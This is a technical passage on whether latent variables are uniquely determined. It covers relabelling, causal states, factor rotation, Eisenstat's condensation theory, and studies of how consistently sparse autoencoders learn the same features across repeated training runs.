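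Removing the noise can also reopen a choice that comparing stochastic errors had settled. At q = 0.11, the symmetric noisy bit has the lowest known stochastic total error, and it treats X and Y alike. The deterministic latents with the lowest total error are X and Y, so a modeller who requires a function of the data must again choose between them.

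## Invariance under relabelling

A modeller who wants a latent that is a function of the data must choose between X and Y for the noisy-copy pair, and the choice should not depend on how the problem is written down. Renaming a latent's values should make no difference. The rule for choosing should also respect the symmetries of the observables, such as the one that exchanges X and Y.

### Removing the names from a latent

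Apart from the names of its values, a deterministic latent is a partition of the joint outcomes into groups. X and 1 − X, for example, define the same partition, so a rule that uses only mediation and redundancy errors cannot distinguish them.

A stochastic latent has no such groups, because one outcome can occur with several of its values. But each value λ implies a distribution over the observables, P[X|Λ=λ]. A modeller can label each value with its distribution and merge values with the same label.

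An earlier example, in which Bob's latent contained noise he couldn't delete, illustrates this. Alice's latent is the block label in the four-by-four table, with 0 for the upper block and 1 for the lower. Bob's latent consists of a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1, and a record of whether the coin matches Alice's label. It has four values, each with probability 1/4.

| Coin | Matches? | Implied distribution of (X1, X2) |
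|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | (1,1) and (1,2): 3/8 each; (2,1) and (2,2): 1/8 each |
| 0 | No | (3,4) and (4,4): 3/8 each; (3,3) and (4,3): 1/8 each |
| 1 | Yes | (3,4) and (4,4): 3/8 each; (3,3) and (4,3): 1/8 each |
| 1 | No | (1,1) and (1,2): 3/8 each; (2,1) and (2,2): 1/8 each |

The four values have only two different names, and merging those that share a name removes the noise and leaves Alice's latent. The merge reduces the entropy of his latent from 2 bits to 1 and each deterministic redundancy error from 1 bit to 0.

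In general, if Λ* is the merged latent, merging reduces the latent's entropy and each deterministic redundancy error by H(Λ|Λ*). It doesn't change the mediation error or the stochastic errors, because Λ gives no information about the observables beyond what Λ* gives.

Merging turns any exact natural latent into the block label, but it does not make every latent deterministic. The two values of Wyner's bit imply different distributions for X and Y (probably both 0, or probably both 1), so merging keeps the values separate. If two modellers each draw Wyner's bit for the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, they will agree on the names of its values, but about 6% of the time they will disagree about which value occurred.

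### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in sequences, builds its hidden states in the same way. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, split a sequence into a past and a future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each causal state's label is arbitrary, but the state can be identified without it, by its set of pasts or its distribution over futures.

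One example is the even process, a random sequence in which 1s always come in runs of even length. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, describe its two main causal states. A past belongs to one state if it ends in 0 followed by an even number of 1s, possibly none, and to the other if that number is odd. Each state groups together infinitely many pasts. Methods that identify a state by a single string of recent symbols need infinitely many states for this process.

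This grouping applies the earlier construction of a minimal sufficient statistic, with the past as X1 and the future as X2. The causal state is therefore a mediator, and it is a function of any other grouping of pasts that predicts the future equally well. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that if such a grouping has the same entropy as the causal state, the two can differ only in their labels and in how they treat pasts with probability zero.

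The uniqueness result covers only functions of the past, so it doesn't show that the causal state is the best latent of any kind. Shalizi and Crutchfield's comparison of two quantities helps to show how good it is. The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal state, and the excess entropy E is the mutual information between past and future. They prove that E is at most C, with equality only when the future determines the causal state. The difference is

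C − E = H(causal state | future).

This is the causal state's deterministic total error, since its other two errors are zero. The causal state is therefore an exact natural latent between past and future when C = E. For example, C and E are both log₂ p for a sequence that repeats with period p.

Suppose that each bit in a long sequence copies the previous bit, with a 0.11 chance of a flip. The causal state is the last bit of the past. Grouping futures by what they imply about the past would give the first bit of the future instead. These two bits are the latents X and Y of the noisy-copy pair, and the direction of prediction determines which one a modeller gets.

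Events in time may have a natural direction, but the direction in which we read things arranged in space is only a convention. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to rows of spins, which are simple models of magnets. In the simplest such row, only neighbours interact and there is no external field. The causal state is the spin just left of the dividing point if we read from the left, and the spin just right of it if we read from the right, so X and Y are tied again.

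### Merging values that are nearly the same

Distributions estimated from data are rarely identical, so a modeller has to merge values whose distributions are close. Unlike exact equality, closeness is not transitive, meaning that A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C.

Suppose a latent has three equally likely values, which give Y = 1 probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the modeller merges values if these probabilities differ by at most 0.05. Merging the lower two first gives a probability of 0.52, which is too far from 0.58 for another merge. Merging the upper two first gives 0.56, which is too far from 0.50. Each merged latent loses less than 0.001 bits of information about Y, but knowing one still leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the other.

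Shalizi and colleagues note the same problem in earlier methods for finding causal states. These methods merge pasts whose forecasts lie within a tolerance of each other, and the result depends on the order in which they examine the pasts.

One could instead merge all values connected by a chain of close pairs. This removes the dependence on order, but it can merge values that are far apart. If the probabilities of Y = 1 are 0, 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 1, all 26 values would become one, including the value that makes Y = 1 impossible and the value that makes it certain.

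Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, study the problem for Markov chains whose states have labels. They measure the error of a merge by how much some state's transition probabilities would have to change to make the merged states exactly equivalent. In one example, state 3 is within a small tolerance ε of both state 1 and state 2. Merging states 2 and 3 requires a change of ε, while merging states 1 and 3 requires at least ¼ + ε. Merging all three requires only 2ε, so a poor choice of pair can be much worse than merging everything. But they also show that merging along chains of close states can require a change of at least nε, for any whole number n.

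There is probably no efficient method that always finds the merged chain with the fewest states, which a modeller might look for to avoid these choices. Kiefer and Tang prove that deciding whether a merged chain of a given size exists within a given tolerance is NP-complete. There may also be no single largest merge. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that, for several definitions of approximate equivalence that require transitivity, two acceptable merges do not always both fit inside a larger acceptable one.

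Shalizi and colleagues' algorithm instead starts with all pasts in one state and splits it only when a statistical test finds a difference. If there are finitely many causal states and the algorithm uses long enough pasts, its chance of finding the wrong states falls exponentially with the amount of data. For the even process, it never found the right model from 100 observations and only occasionally did so from 1000. The guarantee assumes that some pasts have identical forecasts. If all the forecasts differ slightly, enough data will separate all the pasts, and the modeller will again need a tolerance.

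### Dependence on units

Renaming causes a different problem for continuous latents. Their ordinary entropy is infinite, so a modeller might try to choose the smallest mediator by its differential entropy, which replaces the sum in the definition of entropy with an integral:

h(Λ) = −∫ p(λ) log₂ p(λ) dλ.

Multiplying the latent by a constant c adds log₂|c| to this quantity. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, adds 0.85 bits.

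Suppose two equally accurate rulers measure people's heights. X is the first reading in metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Y is the second in centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10. Each reading is a mediator between the two. If the readings are normally distributed, X has a differential entropy of −1.27 bits and Y has 5.37, so the rule selects X. If someone records X in millimetres instead, its differential entropy rises to 8.69 bits and the rule selects Y. A larger unit always lowers the differential entropy, so the rule has no stable answer.

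Mutual information does not depend on units, because it is the difference h(Λ) − h(Λ|X), and changing the unit of Λ changes both terms by the same amount. Wyner's rule and the stochastic errors use only mutual information, so they do not depend on units either. The deterministic redundancy errors of a continuous latent would depend on units if one replaced their conditional entropies with differential entropies.

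Rounding a continuous latent makes its entropy finite, but the choice of scale still matters. Carol, for example, sorted a coin's bias into 16 equal bins. The square of the bias contains the same information, but sorting it into 16 equal bins gives a different partition. Its lowest bin covers biases from 0 to 0.25, which span four of Carol's bins.

One could remove the choice of unit by requiring every latent to have the same distribution, such as a standard normal. *Indeterminacy in Latent Variable Models* (Xi, 2022) studies models that calculate observations from hidden values, and describes how different users can recover very different values even with perfect data. Fixing the distribution of a model's latent leaves only the relabellings that preserve that distribution. For a single standard normal variable, these include reversing its sign, and for several variables they include rotations.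 But fixing the distribution also gives every one-dimensional latent the same differential entropy, so the rule cannot rank them.

### The symmetry obstruction

The second demand concerns the observables. Exchanging X and Y is a symmetry of the noisy-copy pair, and so is flipping both bits. The next table shows how each operation affects the five near-tied candidates at q = 0.11.

| Latent | After exchanging X and Y | After flipping both bits |
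|---|---|---|
| A constant | A constant | A constant |
| X | Y | X |
| Y | X | Y |
| "Both are 0" | "Both are 0" | "Both are 1" |
| "Both are 1" | "Both are 1" | "Both are 0" |

Flipping both bits turns X into 1 − X, which is the same partition, so the table counts X as unchanged.

Suppose a rule takes a joint distribution and returns one latent, and relabelling the observables relabels its answer in the same way. If the rule returned X for this pair, it would have to return Y after the exchange. But the exchange leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the rule must give the same answer as before. The rule therefore cannot return X, or any of the three other candidates that one of the operations changes, which leaves only the constant.

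A neural network that respects symmetries by design must produce an output with at least as much symmetry as its input. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) discusses this general result and illustrates it with the energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is lowest at x = 1 and x = −1. Reflecting the curve about zero leaves it unchanged but exchanges the two minima. A network that respects the reflection can't return either one, so it returns their average, 0, which is a poor answer because the energy has a local maximum there.

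The constant can be an equally poor answer. At q = 0.01 its total error is 0.919 bits, compared with 0.081 for X. A rule limited to deterministic latents can do better by returning the full pair (X,Y), which is also symmetric. At this noise level its total error is 0.162 bits, twice that of X. The constant is the better symmetric choice when q is above about 0.06, and at q = 0.11 it is almost as good as X. For this X and Y, requiring symmetry therefore at most doubles the lowest deterministic total error.

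### Sets and random choices

A rule can also respect the symmetry by returning a set. Exchanging X and Y swaps the members of {X,Y} but leaves the set unchanged. Xie and Smidt suggest that a network should be able to produce all the valid outputs in such a set. To produce just one, their method gives the network an extra input, drawn at random from a set chosen for its symmetry. For the noisy-copy pair, this input could be an arrow pointing to one of the observables.

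A modeller who draws the arrow once and uses that observable for all the data gets X or Y, each with probability ½. Two modellers who do this separately will choose different latents half the time. If a modeller instead draws a new arrow for each observation and doesn't record it, the result is a single stochastic latent that copies X or Y with equal probability. This latent is symmetric in X and Y, and its stochastic total error at q = 0.11 is 0.399 bits, lower than the 0.500 bits for X or Y. Two modellers who use it will get different values only 5.5% of the time. Wyner's bit and the symmetric noisy bit have the same symmetry and even lower stochastic total errors.

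Sampling noise also acts as a random choice. The frequencies in a sample are almost never exactly symmetric, so one observable will nearly always have the lower total error. But about half the time, two modellers with separate samples will disagree about which one it is.

### Whether a canonical answer exists

Lawrence, Xie and Smidt, in their section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), describe two ways to interpret cases where the rule returns a constant or a set. Either some information is missing, or all the less symmetric outputs are equally valid.

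If X was a message and Y a garbled copy, the set {X,Y} leaves out which was which, but no rule that uses only the joint distribution could recover that. If X and Y are readings from two identical instruments, there may be nothing further to know, and a rule that always returned the first reading would depend on the order in which someone listed the instruments. Returning the set is therefore not a flaw in the rule in either case.

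The argument also depends on which labels the modellers already share. If Alice and Bob agree on which observable comes first, they can both follow the convention "use the first one". This would help them communicate, but it would not show that the first observable describes the world better than the second.

The obstruction rules out a single canonical deterministic latent for the pair, but a symmetric stochastic latent could still be the unique best choice under some score. However, it wouldn't suit someone who needs to work out the latent's value from the data.

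When an exact natural latent exists, symmetry causes no difficulty. Any symmetry of the observables maps it to an exact natural latent, and by Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result the two must be the same partition. An approximate latent and its mirror image have the same total error, so they must be close together if that error is small. Choosing between X and Y therefore matters little at q = 0.01, but at q = 0.11 the symmetry leaves a choice between two substantially different latents.

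## Latents with several parts

Two modellers can agree on a latent as a whole and still divide it into different variables. One might describe an ideal gas by its pressure and temperature, and another by its pressure and density. If both know what the gas is made of, each pair determines the other. Every rule considered so far therefore treats the two pairs as the same latent, and none can show whether temperature or density is the better variable to pair with pressure.

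### Rotation in factor analysis

Statisticians know this problem from factor analysis, a method that explains many test scores by a few hidden factors. The model is

X = LF + E.

X is the list of scores. F is a list of independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and E is normal noise that affects each score separately. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each score.

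Let R be any rotation, which means a matrix with RᵀR = I. Define new factors F′ = RF and new loadings L′ = LRᵀ. Then

L′F′ = LRᵀRF = LF,

so the scores stay exactly the same. The new factors have covariance RRᵀ = I, so they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Uncorrelated factors that are jointly normal are also independent. The rotated model therefore meets all the original assumptions and fits the data equally well, however much data there is.

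Suppose a psychologist gives two verbal and two numerical tests. The table shows the loadings before and after a 45-degree rotation, which replaces the factors F1 and F2 with G = (F1 + F2)/√2 and D = (F1 − F2)/√2.

| Test | F1 | F2 | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

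F1 and F2 look like verbal and numerical ability. G looks like general ability, and D looks like a leaning towards words over numbers. If every score has variance 1, both versions imply a correlation of 0.64 between two tests of the same kind and zero between tests of different kinds. The pair (F1, F2) determines the pair (G, D), but F1 and G share only half a bit of information.

Varimax, a rule that the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, picks the rotation that gives each factor a few large loadings and leaves the rest near zero. It squares the loadings, takes the variance of each factor's squared loadings across the tests, and maximises the sum of these variances. In the example, F1 and F2 each have two squared loadings of 0.64 and two of 0, so each has a variance of 0.102. The squared loadings of G and D are all 0.32, so their variances are zero. Varimax therefore selects F1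 and F2. One can still reorder the factors or reverse their signs, but this only renames them.

Varimax favors simple loadings, but the data can't confirm that criterion because all rotations fit equally well. Varimax can also fail to single out one rotation. For example, if the loadings of six tests, plotted as arrows, are equal in length and 30 degrees apart, every rotation has the same varimax score.

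### Independent components

Independent component analysis uses the data to pick a rotation, which is possible if the factors are not normally distributed. Suppose F1 and F2 are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. After the same 45-degree rotation, G and D are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. Exactly one of them is zero at a time, so they share 1 bit of information. A modeller looking for independent factors would therefore reject G and D.

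Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independence can determine the factors behind a set of observables, except for their order, sign and scale. This holds when the observables are linear mixtures of independent factors without added noise, there are at least as many distinct mixtures as factors, and at most one factor is normally distributed. Setting each factor's variance to 1 fixes the scale. Ten factors still have about 3.7 billion combinations of order and sign, but these differ only in notation.

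The result depends on the mixing being linear. Suppose a modeller plots the values of two independent standard normal factors as points in the plane, then turns each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The new coordinates are also independent standard normals, and each way of varying the angle gives a different pair. The same is true of continuous factors with other distributions, because a modeller can convert them to normal ones first. Xi notes that independent component analysis can describe the indeterminacy of non-linear models but can't eliminate it, so the method is unsuitable for recovering a definite hidden quantity such as a person's intelligence.

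### Condensation

Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, assigns one latent Λ_A to every non-empty set A of observables, though most of these latents are usually constants. The set A is the latent's scope, meaning the observables it contributes to. The latents whose scopes include Xi must together determine Xi. They may also contain randomness that the observables don't reveal.

Arrangements can be compared by how much information must be fetched to answer a question about a set B of observables. Answering it requires fetching every latent whose scope overlaps B. Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation* that the entropy of a variable is close to the average length of its shortest encoding, which links this measure to file size. Ordinary compression minimises the length of the whole file, even if answering a small question then means unpacking all of it. *Condensation and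 Relevance* describes the aim of condensation as local relevance, meaning that typical questions need only a small part of the stored information.

The simple score adds up the entropies of the latents fetched. The conditioned score allows the clerk to use latents of wider scope to decode those of narrower scope:

score(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents whose scope contains A and more),

where the sum covers every A that overlaps B. Neither score can be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answer.

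The excess of the conditioned score over H(X_B) has two parts. The first is the dependence among the fetched latents that wider latents don't explain, which resembles a mediation error. The second is the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains given X_B, which resembles a redundancy error. A condensation is perfect if the excess is zero for every possible question.

*Elementary Condensation* gives an example with three words. A fair coin selects the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then chosen with equal probability from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic contains 1 bit, and each word adds 1 more. The next table shows the scores of three arrangements, in bits.

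| Arrangement | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 1 and 3 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each whole word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic with scope {2,3} | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic with scope {1,2,3} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy of the answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Storing each whole word separately repeats the topic three times. If the topic's scope omits word 1, the latent for word 1 has to contain its own copy of the topic, so answering any question about word 1 and another word takes an extra bit. If the topic's scope includes every word, all the scores are perfect. The latent has the same content in the last two arrangements, so their scores differ only because of the choice of scope.

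Under the theory, some rotations are also better than others. In the example with factors of 1 and −1, suppose two tests reveal F1 exactly and two others reveal F2. With F1 and F2 as separate latents, answering a question about the first test takes 1 bit. With G and D as the latents, the same question requires 2 bits, because each contributes to all four tests.

Condensation can't separate latents with the same scope. It combines them into one variable, and the modeller still has to decide how to split it. Pressure and temperature both contribute to every chunk of a gas, so condensation doesn't settle the choice between temperature and density.

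### When a perfect score is possible

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, every observable must determine all the latents that contribute to it. Second, each latent must be independent of every other latent whose scope is not strictly inside its own, given the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own.

The earlier example with X1 = (U,V), X2 = (V,T) and X3 = (T,U) meets both conditions, although it has no natural latent in the strong sense. A perfect condensation gives V the scope {1,2}, T the scope {2,3} and U the scope {1,3}. Describing any one observable takes 2 bits, and describing any two takes 3.

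Other simple distributions have no perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 record whether they match. Any two of these observables are independent, but all three together have only 2 bits of entropy. The next table shows the excess scores, in bits, of several arrangements.

| Arrangement | X1 alone | X2 alone | X3 alone | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
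| Each observable separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 with scope {1,3}, X2 with scope {2,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 with scope {1,2}, X3 with scope {2,3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 with scope {1,2}, X3 with scope {1,3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each arrangement has an excess of 1 bit for a single question. The last three treat one observable as a combination of the other two. Any of the three observables can be that combination, because each records whether the other two match. Symmetry therefore rules out a choice among these three arrangements. The first arrangement has no shared latents, while the others have 2 bits.

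### What perfect condensations have in common

Eisenstat also proves that two perfect condensations of the same observables agree in a cumulative sense. For any set A of observables, if we collect the latents in each condensation that contribute to every observable in A, each of the two collections determines the other.

Let Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables, and let A = {1,2,3}. Alice's collection for A consists of her latents that contribute to all three observables. It is a function of X1, because each observable determines the latents that contribute to it. Bob's latents for X1 determine X1, so they determine Alice's collection too. The same is true of his latents for X2. These two groups of Bob's latents are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents determine Alice's collection, by the theorem that a mediator determines any redund.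 Repeating the step with X3 shows that Bob's collection for A determines Alice's. Exchanging Alice and Bob shows that Alice's also determines Bob's.

Individual latents need not match. In the example with three words, Alice and Bob could both use the topic as the latent for all three words and describe each word by one more bit. Alice's bit separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", while Bob's separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Both condensations are perfect, even under the simple score. But without the topic, Alice's bit for a word gives no information about Bob's bit for that word. The theorem guarantees only that the topic and Alice's bit together determine both the topic and Bob's bit.

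### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem extends the argument to imperfect condensations. Choose several groups of observables, B1, ..., Bk, and let S be the collection of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one observable in every group. Applying the approximate theorem on mediators and redunds k − 1 times gives a bound for any of Alice's latents Λ:

H(Λ|S) ≤ H(Λ|B1) + ... + H(Λ|Bk) + (k − 1 dependence terms).

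Each dependence term is the information that two collections of Bob's latents share beyond what their common members explain. These terms are all zero in a perfect condensation.

Choosing the groups involves a trade-off. Suppose Alice's latent is the bias of a coin, which is either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, and the observables are 100 flips. The table below shows the sum of the reconstruction errors, H(Λ|B1) + ... + H(Λ|Bk), for different groupings.

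| Groups | Sum of reconstruction errors (bits) | Fewest flips that a latent in S can contribute to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 50 | 0.0006 | 2 |
| 4 groups of 25 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 100 single flips | 81 | 100 |

Alice's latent has only 1 bit of entropy, so the last two bounds give no information. Two large groups give an excellent bound, but S may then include a latent of Bob's that contributes to only two flips. The information in Alice's latent may therefore have leaked into latents with quite different scopes.

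Sometimes the leak is harmless. Suppose Bob gives the coin's bias a scope of the first 99 flips and treats the last flip as unrelated. None of his latents contributes to all 100 flips, so a search limited to latents with Alice's scope would find no match. With the flips split into two groups of 50, S contains Bob's bias latent, and the dependence term is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The theorem therefore still matches his latent with hers.

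### Condensations and natural latents

In 2026, Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang proved several results that connect condensations with natural latents. Suppose a condensation has an excess score of at most ε bits for every question. Then, for any set of observables, the bundle of all latents that contribute to at least two of them is a natural latent for those observables in the weak sense. Its mediation error is at most ε, and all but one of the observables together determine it to within ε bits.

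A single condensation therefore provides many natural latents. In the example with U, V and T, the bundle for all three observables is the triple (U,V,T), which any two observables determine. The bundle for X1 and X2 alone is V, which either one determines. Gillen and Chiang show that a natural latent in the strong sense exists when the latents that contribute to every observable in the set nearly determine the rest of the bundle. This condition holds for the set of X1 and X2 but fails for the set of all three observables.

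A natural latent can also be converted into a condensation, where it becomes the latent with the widest scope and each observable becomes its own narrow latent. If each of the natural latent's deterministic errors is at most ε, the excess scores are at most 2ε. The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is therefore a special case of the one for perfect condensations.

With two observables, this conversion turns the errors directly into excess scores. The excess is H(Λ|X1) for a question about X1 and I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2) for a question about both observables. For the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, using a constant as the shared latent gives an excess of 0.500 bits for the question about both X and Y, and using X gives an excess of 0.500 bits for the question about Y alone. Condensation therefore also leaves X and the constant tied.

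Finding a good condensation is also difficult. *Elementary Condensation* notes that the theory describes one but gives no method for finding it. The number of possible scopes also roughly doubles with each extra observable. Three observables have 7 possible scopes, and twenty have more than a million.

### Almost perfect condensation

Requiring a low score for every question is a strict standard. In the coin example, a single flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so a question about one flip has an excess of 0.81 bits, however many flips there are. Eisenstat has proposed a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents and adds two conditions, with a count k and an error ε that the modeller chooses.

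- **Reconstruction:** any set with more than k of the observables that a latent contributes to determines that latent to within ε bits.
- **Independence:** two collections of latents share at most ε bits beyond what their common members explain, provided that each collection includes, along with any latent, all those whose scopes contain its scope.

The coin's bias meets these conditions with k = 24 and ε = 0.015, because 25 flips leave only about 0.0145 bits of uncertainty about it. If every question had an excess score of at most ε, both conditions would hold. The converse fails because a question can involve k or fewer of the observables in a latent's scope.

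Two latents are well separated if at least one contributes to more than k observables that the other does not. The definition exempts latents that contribute to only one observable.

Eisenstat illustrates this with biased dice. Suppose there are 20 dice with unknown and independent biases, and each observation is the sum from rolling two of them. If someone rolls every pair 50 times, each die contributes to 950 observations and shares 50 of them with any other die. The other 900 keep the biases well separated for any k below 900. The biases form an almost perfect condensation if some k in this range is also large enough for reconstruction, which depends on how precisely the latents record the biases.

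According to Eisenstat, if two almost perfect condensations of the same data are both well separated, their latents should match one to one, and matched latents should nearly determine each other in the cumulative sense. If only one is well separated, the latents of the other should fall into groups, one for each latent of the well-separated condensation. If neither is well separated, each latent should still be nearly determined by a small set of latents from the other condensation.

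Eisenstat reports that such theorems are provable but has published neither exact statements nor proofs of them. The agreement theorem for perfect condensations and the objectivity theorem have published proofs. A sketch of an algorithmic version, which replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, works through two cases. Its author suspects that a one-to-one match needs a further assumption, such as that every latent is necessary. Without such an assumption, a modeller could give a constant a large scope of its own without violating reconstruction or independence, but the constant would correspond to nothing in another modeller's condensation.

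The definition also contains choices that Eisenstat calls somewhat arbitrary, such as using the same ε for several quantities. The number of observables can be a poor measure of how informative they are. If a latent describes the shape of a coloured region, 100 colour samples from one corner give less information about it than 100 samples spread over the region. Eisenstat therefore considers replacing the count with a rule about which sets of observables are adequate. One such rule might require every point of the latent's scope to lie close to a sampled point. But the modeller must then choose the rule, and no result yet shows that this choice is even approximately unique.

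### When scales are not separated

The count k determines both how many observables a modeller needs to reconstruct a latent and how different two scopes must be, and these two roles can conflict. Suppose one latent describes the overall shape of a tree that covers 1000 points of a picture, and another describes a branch that covers 400 of those points. If any 600 points reveal the tree's overall shape, k can be 599, and the 600 points outside the branch are enough to separate the two latents. If recovering the shape takes 700 points, k must be at least 699 and the latents are not well separated. The tree's shape may then be impossible to recover without looking at the branch.

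Eisenstat's test case for this problem is a random walk that starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. The observables are the positions X1, ..., Xn. A modeller cuts the walk at some time m and uses the position Xm as a latent that contributes to the whole walk. The modeller then cuts each of the two parts in the same way, and so on down to single positions. Given the position at a cut, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it, so the independence condition holds exactly for any choice of cuts.

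Suppose the walk has 1024 steps and Alice makes her first cut at time 512. Bob makes his first cut at 256 and then halves whichever interval contains time 512. The next table gives direct calculations of how well Bob's latents determine Alice's first latent, X512.

| Layers of Bob's cuts | Nearest cuts to time 512 | Uncertainty about X512 (bits) | Typical error in estimating X512 |
|---|---|---|---|
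| 0 | None | 5.55 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 256 | 5.05 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 256 and 640 | 4.25 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 448 and 640 | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 496 and 544 | 2.75 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 508 and 520 | 1.74 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 511 and 514 | 0.69 | 0.8 |

Although both contribute to the whole walk, Bob's first latent is a poor match for Alice's. But two of his latents from lower layers give a good estimate of hers. Only the nearest cut on each side matters, because those two positions make everything outside them irrelevant. Eisenstat calls this a few-to-one relation, in which a few latents from one arrangement determine each latent of the other.

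How good the match looks depends on the measure. After five layers, Bob can usually estimate Alice's latent to within a few steps, while the walk's position at that time typically varies by more than 20. Yet half of the original entropy remains, because entropy does not depend on how far the wrong values are from the right one. Each further layer removes only about half a bit.

Eisenstat expects the ideas behind almost perfect condensation to yield few-to-one relations like this one, but no published theorem covers the random walk. He asks whether the same analysis extends to the Ising model, a grid of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. Near the critical temperature, large regions of aligned spins contain smaller islands, which contain still smaller ones, so no gap between scales separates one latent from the next. Physicists describe such systems with coarse-grained variables,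 such as the average spin of each block, and can draw the blocks in many ways. It is an open question what the objectivity theorem implies about two descriptions that use different blocks.

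## Evidence from repeated training runs

A neural network finds its latents through training, so researchers can test how much these latents vary by training again from a different starting point. Several studies have done this with sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe the activations of a larger one, meaning the numbers the larger network computes at some layer for each piece of its input. Its encoder turns each list of activations into strengths for thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's fixed direction by its strength and adding the results. Training makes the rebuilt activations accurate while keeping few features active, either by using only the k strongest (a TopK autoencoder) or by penalising the total strength (a ReLU autoencoder).

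### Runs that differ only in their seed

The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that training was robust to the choice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between larger TopK autoencoders.

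Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two runs one to one to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder directions, with cosines of at least 0.7 in both cases.

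Two training runs of an autoencoder with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two runs of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

The threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the factor analysis example, the general factor G would barely count as a match for the verbal factor F1.

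Some unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between runs fell when the autoencoder had more features or kept more of them active, and rose with longer training. They attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training loss.

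### Runs that differ in size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the number of features instead of the seed. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained eight autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and treated two features as matching if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest autoencoder, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.589 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.293 in the larger one, so the smaller autoencoder was missing some information.

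The other features in the larger autoencoder mostly repeated what the smaller one already contained, often in finer detail. Two public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, were also tested, using a looser threshold of 0.4.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be split into simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large autoencoder. The second autoencoder described each direction using about 4 of its 2,304 features, and explained 55% of the variation among the directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany.

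Sparsity can favour such combinations even when they add no information. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could use six features and activate two for each coloured shape, while a larger one could use nine features, such as "blue square", and activate only one. Each description determines the other, so they are isomorphic as latents, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

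These comparisons are about resolution, because the autoencoders do not score equally well. Reconstruction error falls from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Tuning for agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a goal. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M, matched features between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, and averaged the cosine similarities of all the matched pairs. The TopK autoencoders averaged about 0.80.

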